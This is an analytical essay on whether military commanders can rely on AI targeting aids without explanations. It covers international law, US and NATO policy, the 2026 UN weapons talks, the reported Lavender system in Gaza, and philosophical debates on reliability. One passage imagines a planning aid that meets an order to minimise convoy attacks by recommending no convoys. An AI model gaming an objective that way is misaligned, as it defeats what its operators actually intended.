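The phrase "some or all circumstances" fits the reliability envelope well. Reviewers could approve the winter recogniser for open ground and forbid its use as the main evidence in snow. To do this, they would need its error rates by condition, and probably some knowledge of how it works to decide which conditions to test. They couldn't verify any particular target, because the review takes place before there is one. A commander can rely on a good review for the envelope but has to know its restrictions.

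States disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision aids. An aid that only draws a box on a screen doesn't fire anything, so some governments may classify it as ordinary software rather than a means of warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would need a new definition in US policy. The same approach would make sense for Article 36, because an aid that selects which 50 of 5,000 vehicles people look at has more effect on who dies than many components that lawyers already review.

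Diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons at the UN tried to write a related rule. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, would have had states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The chair later dropped a paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

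### What the policies add

The best-known national policy is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), aimed to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which is mainly a concern about the envelope. The department last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that, CSIS reports. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon had published nothing by late September, according to IANS.

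Under the 2023 wording, weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest them after changes. Operators must learn how the autonomous functions work and what their limits are. The screen must be understandable and show the system's status. None of this requires an explanation of why the system picked a particular target, although a commander could hardly exercise judgement without any facts about the target.

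Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the risks. The directive also may not cover an aid that only recommends targets, because it applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Even among weapons, the two categories are hard to separate. Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how people use them.

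The department's broader 2020 AI principles apply more clearly to decision aids. Under the "traceable" principle, staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, which is mechanism-level understanding. Under the "reliable" principle, systems should be tested within well-defined uses, which is a fair description of an envelope. NATO's 2021 principles are similar but add the word "explainability". NATO asks that AI applications be "appropriately understandable and transparent" but doesn't specify to whom or about what, so a general account of the training data and an explanation of one launcher call could both qualify.

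The ICRC has separate positions on autonomous weapons and on AI in military decisions. In 2019 it called for a human-centred approach to military decisions, in which AI supports people's judgement without replacing it, and it has kept to this position since. This means that a commander must make the legal assessment for each attack, with the aid's output as one input. The ICRC's demands on autonomous weapons are more technical. In its 2026 paper, it wanted to keep draft UN provisions on testing in "realistic and variable" environments, and a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

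### How four words left the UN text

The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they mostly don't cover a commander who approves an aid's recommendation. The talks are still the best record of which kinds of knowledge governments are willing to demand.

In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) objected to the removal of a line that had appeared in an earlier draft. The line would have required states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The ICRC's paper shows that by July the four requirements were back in the draft, but they now applied to the weapons' operation and functioning. A commander can explain a weapon's expected effects from its manual, but might need a trace of the particular case to explain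 how it functioned on a given day.

The final session was in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, records the chair acknowledging that some delegations did not see these words as agreed legal terms. The chair also changed a requirement to ensure understanding into one to ensure that the system "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could meet the new requirement without its commanders understanding the system, for example by providing a good manual that they don't read.

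Human Rights Watch (2026) reported after the session that Russia and the United States had insisted on weakening the text, and that the adopted version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. IANS, again relaying The Washington Post, adds that the two delegations also removed a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement was the part of the draft closest to the situation of a commander with a decision aid. It's odd that American diplomats struck out reliability when their own directive demands so much testing, but a government may be happy to follow a rule at home and still not want it in a treaty.

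The remaining text stated that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with international law. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair added that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This mostly describes the weapon's operating envelope, meaning the conditions it can be used in and how it performs in them, but it doesn't include error rates. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Under that reading, knowledge of how the weapon works internally could stay with the manufacturer.

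The report is not binding. A conference in November could have opened treaty negotiations based on it, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. Løvold favours a treaty, but the agreed wording supports the complaint that any one state can now delay a binding rule.

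| Text | Does it bind? | Mechanism | Envelope | The case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, for parties; similar customary rules bind others | No express demand | Useful evidence | Verify this target, weigh this attack, cancel if facts change |
| Article 36 | Yes, for parties | As far as reviewers need it | Decide in which circumstances use is lawful | Nothing |
| US directive (2023) | Only within the department | Operators learn how the autonomy works | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Human judgement over force |
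| NATO principles (2021) | No, a political commitment | "Appropriately understandable" | Tests within defined uses | Unclear |
| ICRC positions | No | Explainability and traceability | Predictability, reliability, testing | A person makes each legal assessment |
| UN report (September 2026) | No | Weapon "can be understood" | Anticipated effects | Control and human judgement |

The last column contains facts and judgements about an attack. Almost none of these is case-level understanding in the strict sense of knowing why the system produced a particular output. Explainability and traceability came closest, but governments defined these terms least, and the UN text no longer includes them.

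Rules specifically for decision aids may come from elsewhere. SIPRI finds that policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI in general since 2023, including in the UN General Assembly. Progress at the UN also looks slow. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US voted against a resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024. Among other things, the resolution authorised the secretary-general to hold a three-day meeting in 2026 for states to exchange views and consider next steps. Within the US, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though the panel's approval alone doesn't make them law.

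### The Lavender reports

The most detailed public allegation that an army used an accuracy figure in place of verification concerns Israel. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers involved in the Gaza war. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

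The sources said staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army approved its general use. After that, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the system had flagged someone. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the sources, the system sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people using a phone once owned by a militant.

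The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own stricter rules.

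Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system, and the six officers are anonymous. The military's reply describes what its directives require, which is weak evidence of what tired officers did in October 2023. Both accounts of the checks could be true if the directives required an independent examination and some units skipped it, but the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender made predictions. +972 cited a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a tool that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. The lecture makes the military's denial harder to accept but doesn't prove that the tool was Lavender.

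If the sources' account is accurate, checking a sample was sensible, and with 300 names the margin of error would be only about 3 percentage points. But checking a sample verifies only the names in it and gives a probability for everyone else. If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on it. The figure might not hold, since the sources said that the rating needed to count as a target changed over time, and a lower threshold would normally let in more mistakes.

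The 90% figure also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is only part of what an attacker must verify. A person can work for Hamas without being a fighter, and a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is protected. The figure does not show who is in a building, and one source described strikes on houses when the intended target was no longer there.

The reported check would have done little about these problems. If the armed wings contain only men, a woman's name on the list is a mistake, and 20 seconds may be enough to notice it, but a male civil defence worker with the wrong phone would stay on the list. Suppose a better check caught half the errors and rejected nobody correctly listed. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong, it would leave 950 names with 50 wrong, cutting the error rate from 10% to about 5%. If an army could feasibly make that check, 90% accuracy without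 it would not be a reason to skip it.

Checking all 37,000 names at 20 minutes each would have taken about 12,300 hours, or roughly a month for 50 analysts working eight-hour days. A government could reply that it had no analysts to spare and that militants at large were a danger in the meantime, and what counts as feasible does depend partly on military needs. But analysts needed to check each person only before an attack on that person, not the whole list before the first strike. The staff who checked the sample had also shown that checking a name was possible.

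The reports raise the same problem for proportionality. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military replied that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it doesn't make these assessments by category. If such a ceiling did replace the assessment, it would be hard to reconcile with Article 57, because the expected advantage from killing a junior militant varies from strike to strike.

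The military defended its use of Lavender by saying that analysts verify each target, not by arguing that 90% accuracy was good enough. It thereby conceded that the duty applies to individual targets, so the main issue is how well analysts examine each one. An examination would add little if the analyst only reread the evidence that Lavender had used, or approved the name because the system was usually right.

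Commanders in these cases have more time than the one facing the launcher in the wooded valley. The launcher may fire or drive off within minutes, so a commander might lawfully act on little more than a label, the aid's good record in those conditions and a quick second look. The +972 sources described an army that tracked people until they went home at night, and an army that can wait hours for someone usually has time to check who he is.

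## Can a commander decide on the strength of reliability alone?

The law of war sometimes lets a commander act on little more than the aid's label and its good record when nothing better is feasible in the time available. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough when the commander has time to ask for reasons.

### What doctors do without explanations

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended accurate but unexplained AI in medicine by pointing out how much of medicine is itself unexplained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Explanations have also sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue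 as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false.

London concludes that where people understand the causes in a field poorly, test results are a better basis for trust than explanations. A commander could borrow the argument as follows:

1. People may act on a method that nobody can explain if tests show that it does the job better than the alternatives.
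2. Tests show that the aid identifies launchers on open ground better than the alternatives.
3. The vehicle on the screen is on open ground, and nothing important has changed since the tests.
4. The commander may therefore act on the aid's label.

The conclusion follows, but the premises are harder to defend in war than in medicine. London wants testers to compare medical AI with standard care before doctors adopt it, and to measure outcomes that matter to patients. An army can test an aid on a range, but it can't easily learn how its real strikes would have gone without the aid. Unlike a tumour, an enemy will also study the aid's weaknesses and move to where the aid misses it.

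People are also less clearly justified in acting on unexplained methods when somebody else bears the risk. A patient takes lithium hoping to benefit, has usually agreed to it and can stop. The crew of a crane lorry gain nothing from the aid and never agreed to its use. A drug that does nothing for one patient in 20 is still excellent, but an aid that is wrong about one launcher in 20 may kill a lorry's crew with each mistake.

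This doesn't defeat the argument, since a scout with binoculars also puts bystanders at risk without their consent. But the alternatives have to include not striking at all, because an aid could be more accurate than every scout in the brigade and still not accurate enough to justify a strike.

### When reliability justifies belief

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general form of this kind of argument. They discuss computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to inspect. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost nothing their computers produced. Durán and Formanek propose *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process, meaning one that tends to produce true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher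 Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we can't expect the same after a lucky cup from a bad machine.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. Verification and validation, which they consider strong evidence, means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with the real world. In *robustness analysis*, researchers check whether differently built models give the same result. For example, one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that used population data for small areas. The other two sources are the method's past successes and failures, and expert opinion. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion rather weak evidence because it can be idiosyncratic.

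There is less of this evidence for a vehicle recogniser than for a simulation. An epidemic simulation starts from written equations, so people can check the program against them. Nobody has written equations for what a launcher looks like, so testers can only compare the recogniser's labels with real vehicles. The case for trusting a recogniser therefore depends almost entirely on its envelope and its record in the field.

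*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that people may have little reason to trust opaque military systems, because their workings are likely to remain a mystery and the systems will therefore always be partly unpredictable. But people can often predict things they can't explain, as doctors did with the effects of aspirin. Not knowing how an aid works does make it harder to predict how it will perform in untested conditions.

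Seeing how an algorithm works can also give people unwarranted confidence in it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general and gives the example of one that identifies criminals. Someone who relied on transparency would feel justified in believing its verdict on a suspect, while a reliabilist would reject the verdict because the algorithm is unreliable. A military equivalent might be a rule that labels as a launcher any vehicle with a long cylinder and two escorts. A commander could understand every step of this rule, and it could still be wrong half the time.

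Opponents of reliabilism sometimes overstate its claims. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use a system's outputs in action and further deliberation. New information, such as the prisoner's story about the decoy transmitter, can overturn a defeasible reason. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies the theory to medicine and holds that reliability can justify a doctor's belief in a result but is not enough to justify acting on it. The doctor still has to consider what would be good for the patient. Similarly, a commander with excellent grounds for believing that a vehicle is a launcher still has to decide whether to destroy it.

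### Do critics hold machines to a double standard?

Commanders have long relied on people who can't fully explain themselves. An experienced scout may be sure that a vehicle is a launcher without being able to say why, and a commander who knows the scout's record will probably act on the report. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque AI overlook this.

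There is evidence that people often don't know why they acted as they did and invent reasons afterwards. Judges, for instance, seem to be about as susceptible as jurors to prejudicial publicity, even when they try hard to be impartial. People are also easily satisfied by poor reasons. In a 1978 study, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in who said "because I have to make copies" than someone who gave no reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies.

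Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to the claims that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, people are mistaken to demand more transparency from it. Hill does not dispute the first claim but rejects the second, arguing that human opacity is "stable, uniform, and safe" in a way that AI's is not. Nobody can see into a judge's mind, but people have long experience of the kinds of mistakes judges make. AI systems come in many kinds, learn from very different data and change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce errors that no person would make.

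Maven's reported results fit this concern. A soldier who can recognise a tank in the desert can usually recognise one in snow, but Maven's success rate apparently halved there. Hill gives a more extreme example of an AI that finds a disastrous way to carry out its instructions. This is far-fetched for a recogniser but less so for a planning aid. If officers asked such an aid to minimise attacks on supply convoys, it could recommend sending no convoys. Any officer would notice that flaw, but might miss a similar one in a subtler plan.

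Still, Hill's reply supports more testing at least as much as it supports more explanation. Hill accepts that opaque AI might not differ from people in any relevant way if there were only one kind of it, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable. A recogniser that an army keeps in one version and tests in many conditions comes closer to this than a language model that its developer replaces every few months.

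A commander can also ask a scout for a fact about the vehicle, such as whether its tube was raised, and the answer is useful even if the scout doesn't know how human vision works. So Zerilli and colleagues seem right that it would be unreasonable to demand an account of every calculation inside an aid when nobody demands one of a brain. But they do want AI to give the kind of explanations people give, such as which factors counted most and what would have changed the outcome. They also think the standard should depend on the stakes rather than on whether a person or a machine decides. By that principle, an army should demand a great deal from an aid that nominates targets, perhaps more than it now demands from its scouts.

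### The clairvoyant's mistake

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued against the idea that reliability alone can justify a belief, using examples of people with psychic powers. FIU's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour*, a set of university lecture notes, retells one of them. Samantha believes she is clairvoyant, although she has no reason to think so. Her supposed power leads her to believe that the President is in New York. He is there, despite evidence that he is somewhere else. Even if her power is reliable, Samantha seems irresponsible to trust it, because as far as she can tell it is no better than a guess.

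A commander who accepts the labels of an untested aid is in much the same position, even if the aid is excellent. A commander who has read the results of the winter trial is in a different position, because those results are a reason to trust the aid's calls over open ground. The objection therefore applies only when nobody has measured the aid's reliability in the conditions where it is being used.

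Durán and Formanek build this requirement into their theory. They expect a researcher who trusts a test procedure to have reasons for trusting it, whereas traditional reliabilism doesn't require anyone to know that a process is reliable. In their example, a well-known simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated gives worthless results if the people running it use a faulty random-number generator to set the starting positions. The winter trial would also have proved nothing if the testers had used another copy of the aid to establish what each vehicle was, because the aid would have seemed perfect.

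Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice a commander has to trust the testers at some point, and the army can make that trust more reasonable by having people outside the programme check the testers' work.

Samantha also ignores the evidence against her belief, and a commander who knows the envelope could do the same. A commander who disregards the patrol's report of drainage pipe because the aid is usually right has good reason to trust the aid in general, but perhaps not about this vehicle. To escape BonJour's objection completely, the commander needs to know the envelope, have some grounds for thinking the case falls inside it, and have an answer to any evidence against the aid's conclusion.

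Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, thinks BonJour's attack fails anyway, because it relies on a highly questionable idea of responsible belief. This may be right as a theory of knowledge, but it would be of little use to an army. If officers could justify trusting any reliable aid, even without evidence of its reliability, the army would have no way to tell its good aids from its bad ones.

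### Is a good record evidence about this vehicle?

Another objection is that a percentage describes a group, and it seems wrong to condemn an individual because of a group. In Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Mrs Smith is driving home at night when a taxi weaves across the road and forces her into a parked car, breaking both her legs. She saw only that it was a taxi. Red Cab owns 60% of the town's taxis and Green Cab owns the rest. Most people think it would be unfair to make Red Cab pay, even though it seems liable under the usual civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

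*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) illustrates the puzzle with a lawsuit over a bus. A court will accept testimony from an eyewitness who identifies the bus as one of the Blue Bus Company's, even if such witnesses are only about 70% reliable. But it will normally refuse to find against the company if the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the local buses.

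Thomson argues that good evidence should provide a sort of guarantee, so that the verdict isn't right by luck. The colour of the bus helped cause the witness's belief, whereas the company's market share had nothing to do with this accident. Enoch and Fisher's *Sense and “Sensitivity”* explains the difference by *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus's market share would have been the same.

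Suppose 95 of the 100 vehicles in an enemy depot are launchers, and a commander picks one and strikes it without looking. That commander has only market-share evidence. Another commander strikes a vehicle because an aid has examined its picture and labelled it a launcher, and 95% of such labels are right. This is closer to having a witness, because the vehicle's own appearance produced the label. Expressing the aid's reliability as a percentage doesn't change this, since a witness's reliability can be expressed that way too.

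However, the share of an aid's flags that are right doesn't show whether the aid is sensitive. A useless aid that flagged every vehicle in the depot as a launcher would be right 95% of the time. The aid in the district with ten launchers among 1,000 vehicles was quite sensitive, since it wrongly flagged only 2% of the other vehicles, yet only 31% of its flags were right. A commander should want both a high share of right flags and a low rate of false flags among vehicles that aren't launchers, and testers can measure both.

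A low average rate of false flags can mislead a commander, because the chance of a false flag depends on what the vehicle would be if it weren't a launcher. Suppose the most likely alternative in this case is a crane lorry. If crane lorries are rare overall, the aid might flag 60% of them but only 2% of all lorries. Testers who recorded a separate rate for crane lorries could warn the commander without explaining why the aid flagged the vehicle. If they didn't, the commander's best clue would be learning that the label depends on the presence of a long cylinder.

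The usual reply to the whole objection is that all evidence is probabilistic. Krauss (2022) argues in *Statistical Evidence* that statistics can be enough to establish legal responsibility. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts already accept them in some lawsuits over harmful substances. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that individualised evidence can be weak and statistical evidence very strong. If 99% of the vehicles in a depot were launchers about to fire, a commander would have better grounds for attacking a vehicle there than for attacking one elsewhere because a witness who is right 55% of the time called it a launcher.

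Courts and commanders also have different purposes. A court decides who should pay or go to prison for something that has already happened, while a commander who strikes a launcher is trying to prevent an attack. This difference weakens the analogy when the target is a vehicle, but the analogy still has some force when the target is a person.

Enoch and colleagues defended the courts' practice by appealing to incentives. As they recall in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they never thought sensitivity alone could vindicate it. If Blue Bus had to pay because of its market share, careful driving would not protect it. Similarly, if an army kills a man because most men with similar phone records are fighters, he can't make himself safer by staying out of the fighting. The objection is therefore stronger against a list of suspected militants, like the one Lavender reportedly produced,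 than against a label that identifies an object as a launcher.

The same applies to estimates of civilian harm. Just Security describes reports that the Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size, and relied heavily on a rudimentary statistical model to assess whether civilians were in buildings it planned to strike. A sector's average could be a reasonable first estimate if nobody could observe the building, but an hour of drone footage of the door would be much better evidence.

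Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects more broadly to statistical inference replacing the qualitative judgements that the law demands. This objection is fair for proportionality, which involves weighing lives against military advantage, but less convincing for deciding whether an object is a launcher, where a good statistic may be better than an officer's impression. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty for targeting, so probably no one accuracy rate would satisfy everybody.

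### Who is in control?

Even if the commander has good grounds for believing the label, somebody has to answer for the strike. In debates on autonomous weapons, *meaningful human control* is the principle that people should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it. The conditions apply to the whole system, including the operators and any software that supports their decisions, so they also cover a commander with a decision aid.

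Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. If children were at the target, the system should detect them, and if their presence gave the commander a reason not to strike, the system should change its behaviour accordingly. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose test for knowledge includes sensitivity, which concerns what someone would have believed if the facts had been different.

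Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was responding to snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. A recogniser that identified launchers by their escort vehicles would fail the tracking condition in the same way.

Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

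Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to know why the system produced each output. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracking to be verifiable, and for a recogniser that requires an envelope that includes some difficult cases, such as launchers without escorts. Understanding the mechanism helps testers choose those cases. Tracing requires somebody to know the system's limits, which means knowing the envelope and enough about the mechanism to recognise when the system is facing a case it can't handle.

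The understanding can belong to anyone in the chain, as long as that person also feels responsible for how the recogniser is used. Suppose the programmers know that the recogniser is poor in snow but think its use is the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility for strikes but, for lack of training, thinks the recogniser works everywhere. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, which creates what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. Giving commanders the envelope is the obvious way to close the gap, if they read it and have time to think about it.

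Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently do all that tracing would require of them. They quote a list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular battle, how much supervision it needs, whether somebody can switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well trained its operators are. A decision aid would need a shorter list because it doesn't fire anything, but a general may have dozens of aids.

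Meeting the conditions also doesn't make a decision right. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, because the weapon does what the commander wants and it is clear whom to blame. When it isn't clear whom to blame, courts may have to adapt. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that judges should adjust the existing principles of command responsibility and accessory liability to cover decision aids.

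### Deciding once or deciding every time

People can be responsible for an outcome because of a choice they made much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use both examples. A third example, automatic collision avoidance on airliners, is closer to the situation in a military headquarters. Pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency. Airlines have policies for when a pilot should override it, and the pilot is supposed to check the equipment before flying or have somebody else inspect it.

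A commander could adopt a similar policy, such as approving every launcher call over open ground and none in snow. This would in effect decide many strikes at once. If officers approve 200 calls under the policy and 95% of such calls are right, they should expect about ten wrong strikes. If the calls are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is less than one in 25,000. The commander who signs the policy knows that some strikes will almost certainly be wrong, though not which ones, and should be willing to defend the expected total. An officer who sees one call at a time, each probably right, might never think about the total.

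Whether a later approval is a separate decision depends on what the approving officer can do. If the officer has no time, no further information and no authority to refuse, the approval only carries out the policy, and calling it human judgement would be misleading. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that growing reliance on decision aids can erode people's critical skills, so even an officer with full authority to refuse may gradually stop using that authority.

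Letting officers depart from the policy isn't always an improvement. If they reject 20 of the 200 calls, and six of the ten wrong calls are among the 20, they save six lorries but also spare 14 launchers. This is better than following the policy only if a wrong strike is more than 14/6, or about 2.3, times as bad as sparing a launcher. A wrong strike in a village probably is that much worse, but it may not be if every launcher is about to fire on a town.

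But no policy can remove the later decision completely. Somebody has to judge whether the vehicle is on open ground like that in the tests, and whether anything has happened that the commander didn't foresee when signing the policy. The law of war still requires somebody to assess each attack. The policy-maker therefore needs the error rates and a realistic idea of how many strikes the policy will produce. The approving officer mainly needs to know where the policy stops applying and what is happening in the valley today. A faithful explanation is most useful to this officer, who may know that something the aid relied on is false.

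### Four decisions compared

How far a commander can rely on reliability alone depends heavily on the decision. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* mentions aids for three very different tasks: proposing targets, estimating collateral damage and suggesting courses of action. The table compares four decisions that an aid might support.

| Decision | Time available | Repetition | Feedback | Reversible? | Value judgements |
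|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds | Many simulated cases, few real ones | Usually quick | No | Mostly made in advance |
| One target | Minutes to days | Frequent | Slow, and poor for missed targets | No | How much doubt and civilian harm to accept |
| Intelligence assessment | Hours to days | Frequent for routine questions | Good if the forecast has a deadline | Until somebody acts on it | What to look for and how to express doubt |
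| Campaign plan | Weeks | Almost none | One outcome with many causes | Partly, if it has stages | Throughout |

Missile defence is the reliabilist's strongest case, because nobody can read an explanation in ten seconds and anyone who wants reasons has to get them beforehand. Suppose an object on a ship's radar is either a missile that would kill all 200 people aboard or a friendly jet with a crew of two. If only lives count, the ship should fire when the chance of a missile is above 2/(2 + 200), or about 1%. If the alternative is an airliner carrying 200 people, the threshold is 50%. The same classification can therefore justify firing in one place and not in another, so the captain needs to know what else is flying nearby.

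A reliabilist would ask for the system's error rates in the air traffic the ship will actually meet. Someone who cares about sensitivity would look especially at how often the system labels aircraft as missiles. The tracing condition also requires some understanding of the mechanism, because whoever switches on the automatic mode has to know what the system will then do, as the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 showed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people can keep control of a limited system by simplifying its surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Air forces similarly keep friendly aircraft out of missile zones. This helps only as long as no aircraft strays into those zones, and some jets strayed into them during the Green Flag exercise.

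The two sides disagree most about the nomination of a single target. If the target is a launcher on open ground, a reliabilist would be satisfied with a low error rate for that terrain and a second look if time allows. Thomson would presumably want evidence from the vehicle itself, and a recogniser can often provide it. If the target is a person, the same principle would require facts about what that person has done, and an accuracy rate for a list of names could not replace them. On either view, the approving officer has to know the aid's limits.

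An intelligence assessment is easier to correct. Suppose an aid gives a 70% chance that an enemy brigade will withdraw within a week. If it has made 100 forecasts at 70%, the staff can count how many came true and estimate its success rate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A reliabilist could accept that record for routine questions. But some forecasts change what happens. Suppose the aid predicts an attack and the commander sends reinforcements. If the enemy then calls off the attack, the staff will record the forecast as a mistake, even though it may have been correct when the aid made it.

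A decision aid may have no record of accuracy on an unusual question, such as whether an ally's government is about to fall. Someone who distrusts bare statistics would then ask for the sources behind the assessment, and the staff generally have time to provide them. An assessment may also pass through several headquarters, and a general who reads it in a summary may not know that software wrote it. The system's name and its record on that kind of question should therefore stay attached to the text.

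Even a committed reliabilist should not accept a campaign plan on the strength of the aid's reliability alone, because there is little evidence of that reliability. London would restrict medical AI to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and nobody has tested a military aid on a representative set of campaigns. Of Durán and Formanek's four sources of evidence for reliability, only robustness analysis and expert opinion are realistic for a campaign plan. The staff could run the plan through several wargames built on different assumptions. Success in all of them would be encouraging, but it would show only that the plan works if one of those sets of assumptions is roughly true.

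The commander therefore has to judge the plan itself. A commander who has checked the premises and compared the alternatives, and who can defend the priorities, has their own reasons for adopting the plan. They could have those reasons even if a stranger had suggested it. The reasons behind the aid's answer are still useful, mainly for showing what the commander may have overlooked.
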